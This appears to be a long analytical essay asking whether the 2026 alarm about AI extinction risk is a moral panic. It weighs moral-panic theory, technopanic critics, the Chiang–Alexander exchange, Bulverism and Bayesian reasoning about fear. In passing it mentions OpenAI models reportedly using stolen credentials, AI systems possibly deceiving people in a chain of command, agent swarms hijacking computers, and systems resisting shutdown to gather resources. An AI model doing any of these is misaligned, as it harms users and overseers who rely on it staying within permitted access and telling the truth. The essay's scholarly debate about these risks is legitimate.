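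Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda replaced the sequence with a checklist in 1994. They looked for *concern*, visible in polls, news coverage and lobbying; *hostility* towards an identifiable enemy; *consensus*, in at least a sizeable part of society, that the threat is real; *disproportionality*, or more concern than the objective harm warrants; and *volatility*, or a quick rise and fall.

The events of September 2026 fit this list unevenly. Concern was certainly high. It was probably volatile too, since, as Michael Serazio (2026) points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the open letter of March 2023 had raised almost the same alarm. Consensus is harder to find, because sceptics were publishing within days. In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) thinks unopposed public outrage has become rarer since the 1960s because rival experts and activists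 can now easily find an audience. It is also unclear who the folk devil would be. In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode (2008) finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without one, but neither a computer program nor the head of a trillion-dollar company is much like a folk devil such as a teenager on a scooter.

Garland separates moral panics, in which people disapprove of a threat to a moral code, from reactions to hazards such as nuclear accidents, in which people are unsure about a material danger. Alarm about students who cheat with chatbots is mostly moral panic, while fear of extinction is mostly a reaction to a hazard. He warns against drawing the line too sharply, because people who start by worrying about their safety often end by questioning a way of life. Still, showing that the outcry over cheating was a moral panic tells us little about the fear of extinction.

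### Out of proportion to what?

Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the whole concept of moral panic rests on disproportionality, the criterion scholars have disputed most. The classic dispute was about street robbery. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that Britain's alarm about "mugging" in the early 1970s was out of all proportion to the threat, partly because the crime figures had not become dramatically worse. In *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1995, first published in 1986), Waddington found two basic errors in this argument.

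One was statistical. Hall and colleagues had confused the rate at which crime was growing with the size of the increase. Suppose a town has 100 robberies one year, 150 the next and 210 the year after. The growth rate falls from 50 to 40 percent, but the yearly increase rises from 50 robberies to 60. Someone who looks only at the growth rate could call the public hysterical in the third year, even though there were more robberies than in either of the previous two.

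Waddington also pointed out that Hall and colleagues contrasted a panic with a "sober, realistic appraisal" but gave no criteria for telling one from the other. This objection applies far beyond robbery. Without an independent measure of the threat, a scholar can call any reaction excessive simply because he does not share it.

Goode replied that such critics contradict themselves when they say that nobody can compare concern with harm and then call the concern a rational response to the harm. He argued that scholars can make the comparison, and used the American alarm about LSD in the 1960s to show how. In 1966 the chairman of a New Jersey commission called LSD a greater danger to the country than the Vietnam War. The journal *Science* printed a study linking the drug to chromosome damage, and the press gave far less attention to other researchers' refutation of it in 1971. Goode also compared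 hazards with one another, noting that Americans were much more alarmed about a supposed syndrome in babies exposed to crack cocaine, which turned out to be false, than about the well-established damage that alcohol does to fetuses.

These comparisons answer Waddington fairly well because they rely on evidence about the drugs. Goode's further clues are less convincing. He suspects a panic when people use words like "plague", "unprecedented" and "wildfire", but people also use those words when they are accurate. He also suspects one when atrocity stories turn out to be false, which is a much better clue, though somebody has to check the stories.

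Researchers could check fears about LSD by examining people who had taken it, but there are no past cases of human extinction from AI to examine, so a test of whether the fear is disproportionate has to use probabilities. Rough arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on them. If the chance of extinction within ten years is one in ten, the expected loss is more than 800 million lives, and it is hard to imagine an excessive public reaction. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is about 80,000 lives, fewer than die on the world's roads in a month, and the front pages of September 2026 look badly misjudged. Some philosophers object to multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses. But on almost any method, someone who calls the fear disproportionate needs a reason to think the probability is low, and neither the history of Mods and Rockers nor the tone of a headline is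 such a reason.

Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade showing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to debunk the claim that child pornography on the internet was a major problem. After looking at the evidence, Jenkins concluded that it was a serious and neglected problem. Garland also recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, several leading scholars of moral panic declined to apply the term, although the reaction seemed to meet the criteria. He attributes this partly to uncertainty about the threat, but mainly to their unwillingness to express scepticism in front of so many victims. Scholars of AI face the same uncertainty but have no comparable victims to make them hesitate, so they may find it easier to call something a moral panic too early.

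Cohen himself did not think that calling something a moral panic meant the problem was imaginary. He later wrote at length about the opposite error, *denial*, in which people react too little. Garland notes that the field has never developed a category for a reaction that is about right.

### Technopanic

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, wrote about "technopanics" in a law journal in 2013 and helped apply the idea to AI a decade later. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use his definition of a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a medium or technology. The response does not have to be disproportionate, so an intense response to a truly dangerous invention would also count. They more or less accept this, writing that the label does not mean a technology is harmless and that algorithms "can pose real threats".

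They are most convincing about the press. In February 2023 a *New York Times* columnist published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer remarked that a company would normally fix such a bug and apologise to the customer, but that this conversation had become one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. Editors then competed to print the most outlandish claim, and in June *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover.

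Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also list signs of a technopanic, including quasi-religious language, repeated references to films like *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping regulation. Treating a call for sweeping regulation as a symptom assumes that such regulation is unwarranted, which is the point in dispute. Some of their examples of extreme rhetoric are also fairly calm. They include the physicist Max Tegmark's remark that a superintelligence would probably wipe people out because it was competent and had goals misaligned with theirs, not because it was evil or conscious. The remark summarizes the safety researchers' argument and corrects the *Terminator* picture of AI. Whether Tegmark is wrong depends on evidence about AI systems, not on how frightening his remark is.

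### A panic fed from above

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that alarm will produce rules that hold back useful inventions. Critics who want much tougher enforcement against AI companies have arrived at a similar diagnosis. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. **"AI" has no single referent.** People use the word for computing methods, particular models, apps, data centres and machines that do not exist yet, and they switch between these without saying so.
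2. **Panic makes AI look like one agent.** Protesters' posters combine killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. By blaming all of it on "AI", people turn a mixed collection of technologies into a single being with a will of its own, and lose sight of the human decisions behind each one.
3. **The companies' leaders feed the panic.** In Cohen's model, respectable outsiders condemn a marginal group. Here chief executives, chief scientists and investors warn about their own products, because a machine that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable.
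4. **Attention leaves material harms.** While people debate whether a future machine could escape control, they neglect energy and water use, working conditions, surveillance and the taking of other people's data.

Asking which kind of AI a claim refers to is useful well beyond this argument. Luccioni and LaCroix cite Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, who told an interviewer that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs that help most with climate research are mostly small, while the large language models behind the boom in data centres have so far been of little use for it. Huang's advice sounds reasonable only if the listener does not distinguish between the two.

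But a statement about a particular system can be clear even if the general term is vague. The claim that OpenAI's models used stolen credentials in July 2026 is clear under any definition of "AI". Luccioni and LaCroix's diagnosis also has the problem they identify, because it treats the fear of extinction and the protests against data centres as one moral panic about AI, although they regard the protests as a response to real damage.

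The "inverted" panic in the third step is less new than Luccioni and LaCroix suggest. Garland mentions record producers who tried to provoke a moral panic about ecstasy at Acid House raves because the outrage would give their music free publicity. Goode and Ben-Yehuda considered the theory that elites engineer panics about problems they know are exaggerated, and concluded that elites usually play a marginal role. Luccioni and LaCroix write that industry leaders "actively" cultivate and weaponise alarm. To show that, they would need evidence of what those leaders believe and intend, such as internal messages, but they offer none.

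Luccioni and LaCroix do try to measure how large the harms of AI are. They report that employers cited AI as a reason for more than 100,000 American job cuts in 2026, and that turning all of Google's daily searches over to AI agents would take 200 gigawatts, almost half the average load on the American grid. The jobs figure relies on what employers said, and Luccioni and LaCroix suspect that employers use AI as an excuse. The power figure describes a change that has not happened.

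They make no such attempt for catastrophic risk. They call it "speculative" and "hypothetical" and describe talk of it as inflated, but they don't estimate its probability or discuss the safety tests that bear on it. They define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, so they need at least a range for the size of the harm people fear. Instead, they assume it is small. Waddington's objection to Hall and colleagues therefore applies to them too, and they borrow part of their argument from the same book.

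The last step of the argument needs evidence that attention moved from one subject to the other, and some of what they report suggests otherwise. They say that data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand temporarily halted construction. People might have cared even more about data centres if nobody had mentioned extinction, but the two concerns evidently grew together.

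### The columnists of autumn 2026

Newspapers and magazines carried simpler versions of these arguments. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and on journalists' deference to scientists. He also cites a warning from Jack Stilgoe, a science-policy expert, that talk of existential threats may obscure present dangers, whether or not anyone intends it to.

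In October Ball wrote that the real counter-argument to the insiders was "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". This comes close to displacing the evidence, because nobody can say whether the framing is misleading without some idea of the probability. Ball's September column was better. There he complained that no one had asked how Hubinger got his 10 percent, which seemed to have no basis. Hubinger ought to answer that question about evidence, and so should anyone who puts the chance near zero.

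Lind objects less to the fear than to the laws it might produce. He writes that there is no "one" AI, only a tool with different uses in defence, commerce, communications and medicine, so existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat. Luccioni and LaCroix also want governments to apply the laws they already have. This is sensible advice about fraud or a defective product, where a court can compensate the victims afterwards, but it would not help after an extinction. Lind's confidence that existing law can handle *any* threat therefore depends on the worst threats being very unlikely, which Coxon and Hubinger deny.

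The bluntest critics focused on money. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), Paris Marx argued that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour read the insiders' warnings as a claim that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in his resignation post.

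Nate Soares had made the opposing case on the news site Zeteo the day before Marx's essay. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about superintelligence for years. He argued that the threat is real and that people must heed the warning signs immediately. He also had something to sell, though it was a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rather than an AI model.

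Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, took a position between the two in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He also defended Coxon against false claims about his career, pointing out that Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the two companies think, but that some of his other statements were speculative or outside his expertise. This distinction is a good answer to both Sanders, who treated the insiders as authorities on the danger itself, and anyone who thinks their testimony is worthless.

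In *Some of All Fears*, the technology commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) began badly, explaining the warnings by saying that "some people are just crazy". But he then considered the feared scenarios one at a time, which most of the others had not done. He argued that biological weapons that could kill billions are very hard to make, that launching a nuclear missile requires several people, and that most large financial institutions keep backups disconnected from any network. A safety researcher might reply that an AI system could deceive the people in the chain of command, or that laboratory work will get easier. Sharp might be wrong on every point, but he and the researcher would be arguing about the danger itself.

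### Does alarm pay?

The companies plainly benefit from alarm. Coxon's post put Anthropic on television for days. Thickstun had already remarked that investors hear "dangerous" and think "powerful". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, adds that companies valued so highly need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He jokes that a machine that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails. He wrote this while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's sale in November was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

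The warnings did not frighten investors away from the sale, but investors also had the company's accounts to study, so the sale's success doesn't show that the warnings attracted them. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a headline about the existential risks that Anthropic mentioned in a filing, but American companies that offer shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, so Anthropic may have mentioned them more for legal reasons than for marketing. Serazio examined more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including empowerment and efficiency. When companies advertise to customers, they apparently prefer to show AI helping with tasks such as organising a book club rather than to present it as dangerous.

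Fear of AI could also benefit the leading laboratories by encouraging regulation. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that licences, costly compliance procedures and thresholds based on computing power could protect these laboratories from smaller competitors, though they add that this depends on how the rules are designed. One of their examples is President Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed reporting duties only on developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. A threshold that high applies to the largest developers and exempts nearly everyone else, whereas a licence that every developer had to buy would burden smaller developers more.

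Many of the people who raise the alarm have no AI to sell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, long before there was a chatbot industry to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for governments to shut down all large training runs and, if necessary, to bomb data centres that break the ban. An AI company would be unlikely to commission that message as marketing. Outsiders can have other motives, such as book sales, donations and fame, and companies can profit from warnings they did not write. But Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that the main proponents are company leaders and investors leaves out much of the history.

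Alarm also hurts the companies, and several of the harms became visible in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not offer them again until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This suggests that a reputation for building dangerously powerful models can keep a company's best products off the market for nearly three weeks, though it does not show that Anthropic's own warnings prompted the order.

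AI companies that talk about their own accidents seem to give regulators something to investigate. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

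The antitrust suit of 18 September bears most directly on the question, because the warnings are part of the complaint. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit may fail, but a company that issued warnings for purely commercial reasons would still have to weigh it against the free publicity.

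None of these setbacks proves that the companies' motives were pure. Executives may have expected to profit from the warnings and miscalculated, or they may consider an inquiry and a lawsuit minor compared with a record share sale. Better evidence would come from internal documents, the timing of warnings relative to fundraising, or experiments in which investors read the same prospectus with and without a warning. So far, there is good evidence that alarm about AI brings the companies some benefits. It is plausible but unproven that some executives raise the alarm to get those benefits, and this motive is a poor explanation for the warnings from Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Soares.

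The marketing explanation also fits too many statements. Luccioni and LaCroix treat alarm and hype as strategies that support each other, so in their view an executive who predicts catastrophe is selling, and so is one who predicts a cure for every disease. They may well be right that both are selling, but if the explanation fits both predictions equally well, it cannot help anyone decide which to believe.

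Serazio recognizes that a warning can be both alarmist and a form of advertising, and that the risk it describes can still be real. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglary, but burglaries still happen. Its customers should give its brochure less weight and check crime figures to judge the risk.

At least one of the AI companies' warnings can be tested in a similar way. Sharp calls the AI leaders' fears "vague and unfalsifiable", but he quotes one that gives a time frame. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he worried a swarm of AI agents could, within six to twelve months, be capable of taking over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His company was about to sell shares. Between March and September 2027, security researchers can test how close AI agents have come to that ability, and their findings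 won't depend on Anthropic's share price.

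## Does the origin of a fear show whether it is justified?

Critics have also explained warnings about AI by causes other than the hope of selling shares. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang rejected the marketing explanation. He reasoned that if the technology giants were spreading fear of superintelligence to distract people from what they did with users' data, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, but he was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang concluded that the frightened people probably meant what they said, and he looked for the cause in habits of mind they were unaware of. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thought this was no way to assess a risk. Their exchange is a good test of what the origin of a fear can show, because both argued well and neither examined an AI system.

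### Strawberry fields

Chiang starts with an example Elon Musk gave a magazine, in which an AI that picks strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang argues that so many technologists don't because they are used to technology companies, which pursue growth single-mindedly and try to wipe out their competitors.

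Chiang also argues that the imagined AI lacks *insight*, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Corporations lack it too, he says, because capitalism doesn't reward the people in charge for using theirs. The imagined AI has no working off switch, just as internet companies faced almost no regulation. He concludes that Silicon Valley's capitalists "have unconsciously created a devil in their own image". This applies to billionaires the idea of projection that Szollosy used to explain robot films. Chiang also draws a conclusion about the danger, writing that the fears are probably genuine but "that doesn't mean they reflect a real threat".

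Alexander replied in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted the resemblance and offered a reason for it. Evolution favours whatever leaves more offspring and markets favour whatever makes money, regardless of what else people value. A superintelligence with a fixed goal would be similar. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

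Alexander could not see how this likeness made the machine less of a worry. He compared Chiang's reasoning to arguing that because fusion power plants would resemble stars, stars are the *real* fusion power plants, and therefore nobody will ever build a fusion plant. If anything, the likeness is a modest reason to expect trouble from a machine without a conscience, since a company staffed by people with consciences can still do harm when it is profitable.

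Alexander also criticized the diagnosis of projection, which he thought anyone could make about anything. To illustrate, he suggested that Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists suck up the money that should go to the humanities, and that Watson and Crick pictured DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. Black holes exist and DNA is a double helix, so the ease of finding such a likeness can't be evidence against a theory. In his own practice, Alexander is reluctant to assume that a patient is projecting. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, suggest that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children.

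The parodies show that a clever writer can find a likeness almost anywhere, but Chiang's may still be more than a coincidence. People who built ruthless companies may well find ruthless machines easier to imagine, and a survey could test this by comparing them with people who run charities. Alexander's historical objection is stronger. According to him, the theory came from Nick Bostrom in Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Silicon Valley's business culture poorly explains why Bostrom thought of the danger, though it might still explain why Musk found the idea so convincing.

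### Was Chiang writing about AI at all?

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One commenter on Slate Star Codex summarised Chiang's thesis as being that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires give for fearing AI. On this interpretation, Chiang uses superintelligence to depict the billionaires themselves, and his comparison doesn't imply that AI is safe, because he thinks capitalism is dangerous. Another reader thought Chiang had identified part of the risk from AI, since the companies most likely to build a very powerful AI put money first.

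Chiang's later remarks support this defence. He told the interviewer Ezra Klein that people who fear a new technology are mostly afraid of what capitalism will do with it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. But the defence doesn't cover the 2017 essay's claim that readers need not worry about Google's DeepMind research division. That claim is about AI research, and a resemblance between executives and an imaginary strawberry-picking AI can't support it.

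He did give one argument that could. Chiang wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could imagine it in almost any form "with equal justification", such as a kindly genie that solves the world's problems or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for people to understand. This is an *object-level* argument, meaning that it is about superintelligence itself and not the people discussing it. If it is right, we need some other explanation for why people imagine a ruthless superintelligence, and Silicon Valley's habits may be one.

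Alexander said he would answer an object-level argument when Chiang got around to making one. A reader pointed him to the passage about the genie and the mathematician, and others responded to it. One wrote that if superintelligence is equally likely to take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would lead someone to think most of them safe. Another joked that if he cared only about theorems and were powerful enough, he would turn other people's atoms into more brain to prove better ones. The same reasoning underlies Russell's argument about off switches, which is that continuing to run and gathering resources could help systems achieve very different goals. So even if nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, some kinds of behaviour may be more likely than others.

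Those replies assume that a very capable system would pursue its goal without limit, but Chiang's mathematician might be content to publish. Whether trained AI systems will behave like single-minded maximisers is one of the main disputes between people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't, and researchers can study it without knowing anything about Musk. Someone who wants to dismiss the strawberry scenario would do better to cite Chiang's later *New Yorker* essay, in which he argues that an "intelligence explosion", with programs designing ever better programs, becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions.

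### Bulverism and the people in robes

Alexander was accusing Chiang of the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a belief true or false only by where it came from. The Oxford scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis called one common form of it *Bulverism*, in which a writer assumes that his opponent is wrong and then explains how he became so silly. Lewis named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a small boy heard his mother dismiss his father's point about triangles by saying he made it only because he was a man.

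Lewis gives the example of a man who has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself" (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023), because studying the man's wishes can't settle it. If the sum is wrong, a psychologist can then ask why he got it wrong.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski followed this order in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published on his site, Idle Words. He laid out Bostrom's argument in six premises and then made eleven objections to it. He argued, for example, that people can't define intelligence well enough to know whether a machine could keep increasing it. He also argued that a cleverer being may not be able to control a less clever one, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a cat carrier. A third objection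 was that the neural networks of the time improved mostly because engineers fed them more data, so it was hard to see which part of itself an AI would change to become smarter. These are claims about AI, and they could be right or wrong whoever makes them.

Cegłowski then made eleven further arguments from what he called the outside view. In his example, people in funny robes come to your door and persuade you, after an hour, that a UFO will arrive in two years. You take the *inside view* if you consider their reasons, and the *outside view* if you consider the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way they speak in unison. He argued that AI alarm looks bad from outside because it involves an all-powerful being, a pressing deadline, a need for money and, by his count, four different routes to immortality, and he called it a religion. A year before Chiang described his devil, Cegłowski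 also compared Silicon Valley's believers to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who mistake their own shadows on the tent for a monster.

Cegłowski resisted an argument he couldn't refute because his own sense of being convinced had misled him before. He used to drive home at night through the Vermont woods, listening to a radio show about the paranormal, and would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He credits Alexander with the lesson he drew. Alexander had noticed that each crackpot history he read convinced him until he read the next, and since they contradicted one another, he decided that he couldn't trust his own sense of being convinced. Someone who knows this about himself has good reason not to reorganise his life after reading one persuasive book.

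Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers all twenty-two of Cegłowski's arguments. Gray agreed that an idea that looks cranky deserves some initial suspicion, but he thought appearances should count for much less once someone has heard the reasons for it. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost money. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and we can tell them apart only by their arguments and results.

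Gray also proposed that a useful argument should work better against a false claim than against a true one. A clown who says that two and two make four is as easy to mock as one who says they make five, but only the second clown's sum leads to a contradiction. Calling AI alarm a religion does poorly on this test, because the resemblance would be much the same whether Bostrom was right or wrong. The comparison is probably not worthless, since groups that predict the end of the world have a bad record.

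Gray's advice is less useful to people who can't judge the technical arguments, which was Cegłowski's worry. But Cegłowski's talk opened with a better example to follow. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists took the question seriously and calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Knowing that fire from heaven is a very old religious idea would not have helped them work out whether nitrogen burns. Cegłowski argued that physicists understood nuclear reactions much better than anyone understands minds. That makes the risk from AI harder to calculate, but the personalities of the people attempting the calculation are still not evidence about that risk.

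Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's 2016 talk and quoted his remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment", but left out the words "given our current technology". Without that qualifier, his comment on the state of research in 2016 reads as a permanent fact. AISI and the AI companies now run experiments on AI risk, though on systems well short of superintelligence. The talk's comparison with religion still sounds fresh because it never depended on what AI systems could do.

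### When the source of a belief matters

Lewis went too far in thinking that people who look for tainted beliefs by speculating about other people's wishes merely make fools of themselves, because the origin of a belief can show that it is unjustified. Suppose a man believes that it is four o'clock because he has looked at the kitchen clock, and his wife remembers that the clock stopped last week. She has shown that he has no good reason for his belief, although it may still be four o'clock. This is a *debunking argument*, which holds that a belief lacks justification because what caused it has no connection with whether it is true. It avoids the genetic fallacy as long as it concludes only that the belief is unsupported, not that it is false.

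Sigmund Freud's theory of religion is the classic example of explaining a belief by its origin. He tried to give a psychoanalytic basis to the view that God is only a human projection. *Freud's Dad & Dawkins' Delusion*, published on the Christian website bethinking, objects that people who argue this way assume believers are wrong and then explain why they believe. That may be fair to some of Freud's followers, but Freud conceded in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927) that a belief born of a wish could still be true.

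To debunk someone's fear of AI, a scholar would have to show that culture produced the fear and that the person would have been just as afraid if AI were harmless. This is easy to show for someone who knows about AI only from *The Terminator*, because the film would be just as frightening if AI were harmless. But a person who saw the film at twelve and studied Russell's argument at thirty has a second reason for concern. To debunk that reason, the scholar would have to show that the film had distorted the person's judgement of the argument, and the best way to show this would be to find a mistake in the argument.

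The origin of a fear also matters when people have to take somebody's word for it. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students at Boston University, write that we obviously have to discount the hype from people who benefit enormously when others believe it. Discounting it, as we would a burglar-alarm company's brochure, means giving it less weight, not believing the opposite.

Self-selection is a separate problem, and it affects honest people too. Most people who work on AI safety chose the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. If nine out of ten people at a safety conference expect a disaster, that figure partly reflects who decided to attend, as would a low figure at a gathering of sceptics. A hundred people who were all persuaded by Bostrom's book also didn't reach their views independently. A survey of people who chose their field for other reasons would be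 more informative, as would the opinion of someone who had changed their mind.

These discounts apply to claims that listeners must take on a speaker's word, not to arguments they can check for themselves. For example, Dario Amodei's shareholding matters when judging a statement that he is worried, but not when judging a proof he publishes.

### How much should a fear count?

Bayes' rule shows how much an explanation of a fear can change the probability of a threat. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9 that AI poses a real threat, a probability of 10 percent. The numbers here are illustrative, and the 10 percent is unrelated to Evan Hubinger's estimate. To update on new evidence, she multiplies her odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the threat is real than if it isn't.

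| What she learns | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people are afraid, and fear is somewhat likelier if the threat is real | 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | about 14% |
| Many people are afraid, but culture makes fear equally likely either way | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Independent evidence points to a threat | 5 | 5 to 9 | about 36% |

In the first row, 1.5 divided by 10.5 is about 0.14. Suppose a scholar then convinces her that people raised on *Frankenstein* would have been just as frightened of a harmless machine. She should now use the second row, and her estimate returns to 10 percent, not to zero. The cultural explanation means the fear no longer counts as evidence, but it doesn't affect whatever reasons she had for starting at 10 percent.

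The fear should *lower* her estimate of the danger only if people would be more likely to be afraid if AI were harmless than if it were dangerous. This could happen if, for example, companies talked about danger mainly when their products were too weak to sell in any other way. But a critic would need evidence that this was happening, and showing that the fear has a cultural source would not be enough.

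In this scheme, Cegłowski's outside view belongs in the starting odds. Someone impressed by the long history of failed prophecies might start at odds of 1 to 99, and the same independent evidence would then raise her estimate from 1 percent to only about 5 percent. She could reasonably remain a sceptic but not ignore the evidence, and a few more findings like it would be enough to worry her.

The word "independent" in the third row is needed to avoid double counting. If people are afraid because they read about an alarming safety test, treating both the test and their fear as evidence counts the test twice.

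### Putting the sceptics on the couch

The same method that explains away fear of AI can also explain away doubt about it. Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, used it in two articles. *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* calls it "wishful thinking" to regard AI as just another tech cycle. The other argues that society is in the first stage of grief, denial, because people are afraid of losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. Ynet's *Why even the smartest minds are in denial about AI* attributes doubt to "identity threat" and quotes an artist who felt as if someone had broken into his studio at night and touched his brushes.

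This is Chiang's argument with status in place of capitalism, and it's about as plausible. A professor who has a motive to believe that a machine imitates her work badly may still be right, and she has probably read more machine-written essays than Rosenberg has.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, also uses the language of psychology, calling much scepticism "cope", but he gives reasons for thinking the sceptics are wrong. He answers the claim that AI is incompetent by listing things it does well, such as translating, coding and diagnosing illnesses. Some sceptics call chatbots "stochastic parrots" that merely predict the next word. Mounk replies that a system that does in a moment what took skilled people weeks will change the world however it works. A critic can dispute these points without considering what Mounk fears.

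Kumar and colleagues are more careful still. They argue that academics and artists accept weak arguments against AI because they have a lot to lose from it, and they cite the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. But they add that this doesn't refute the critics, who are also experts on the institutions AI may be damaging, and they go through the criticisms one at a time. On the environment, for example, they calculate that a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for all of an average American's activities. They find the forecasts of data-centre growth more troubling. In examining another argument, they quote Chiang, who has called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the text on the web. Chiang gave a psychological explanation of Silicon Valley's fears of AI in 2017, and critics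 like him are now being given one too.

The sceptics object to this treatment. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), Emily Bender, a computational linguist and co-author of *The AI Con*, argues that the label dismisses critics out of hand by making them seem frightened, ill-informed or wishful. She says they have understood the claim that AI is inevitable and full of promise, and reject it because they would rather discuss the harm that companies do in building and selling these systems. A safety researcher who is told he is in a panic could make most of the same complaint. Bender sometimes uses dismissive labels herself, calling her opponents "tech bros" and "cheerleaders".

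The lawyer Richard Stevens made a more technical objection in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026). He accuses Rosenberg of conflating *denialism*, the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof, with *denial*, a way of coping with discomfort. A person can disagree about the future of AI without doing either. Stevens also points out that Rosenberg doesn't name a single denialist. It would also be Bulverism to dismiss Stevens's objection because he writes for a centre devoted to "human exceptionalism" and so can be expected to defend people who doubt machines. Readers can check for themselves whether Rosenberg names anyone.

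Comparisons with grief can be harmless. In Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, the theorist Benjamin Bratton sorts reactions to AI by the stages of grief, but he calls this "mere typology" and not a psychological diagnosis. He also says that all these reactions are inadequate, but that this doesn't mean there are no real risks.

### A trauma theory from inside LessWrong

Some members of the safety community have analysed their own side in this way. In mid-2025 a LessWrong member who writes as Valentine and had been part of the community since 2011 posted *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He thought the concern about AI was real, but people's desperate tone struck him as something else, as if they were "excited and transfixed by the horror".

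Valentine's parents had told him that every generation has its own end of the world. His father thought that people who can't face their own deaths project the fear onto the world. Valentine suggested an earlier cause. Perhaps many very clever people were hurt as infants, before they had words or a sense of time, and the pain still affects how they see reality. In his account, they describe the world as horrifying in the way an infant cries, and other people with the same injury agree. The agreement feels a little like an answer, but nobody gets held, so the crying gets louder. As an illustration, he recalled telling a stranger at a retreat that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The man said he didn't follow all of it but that Valentine seemed upset, and when he offered a hug, Valentine burst into tears.

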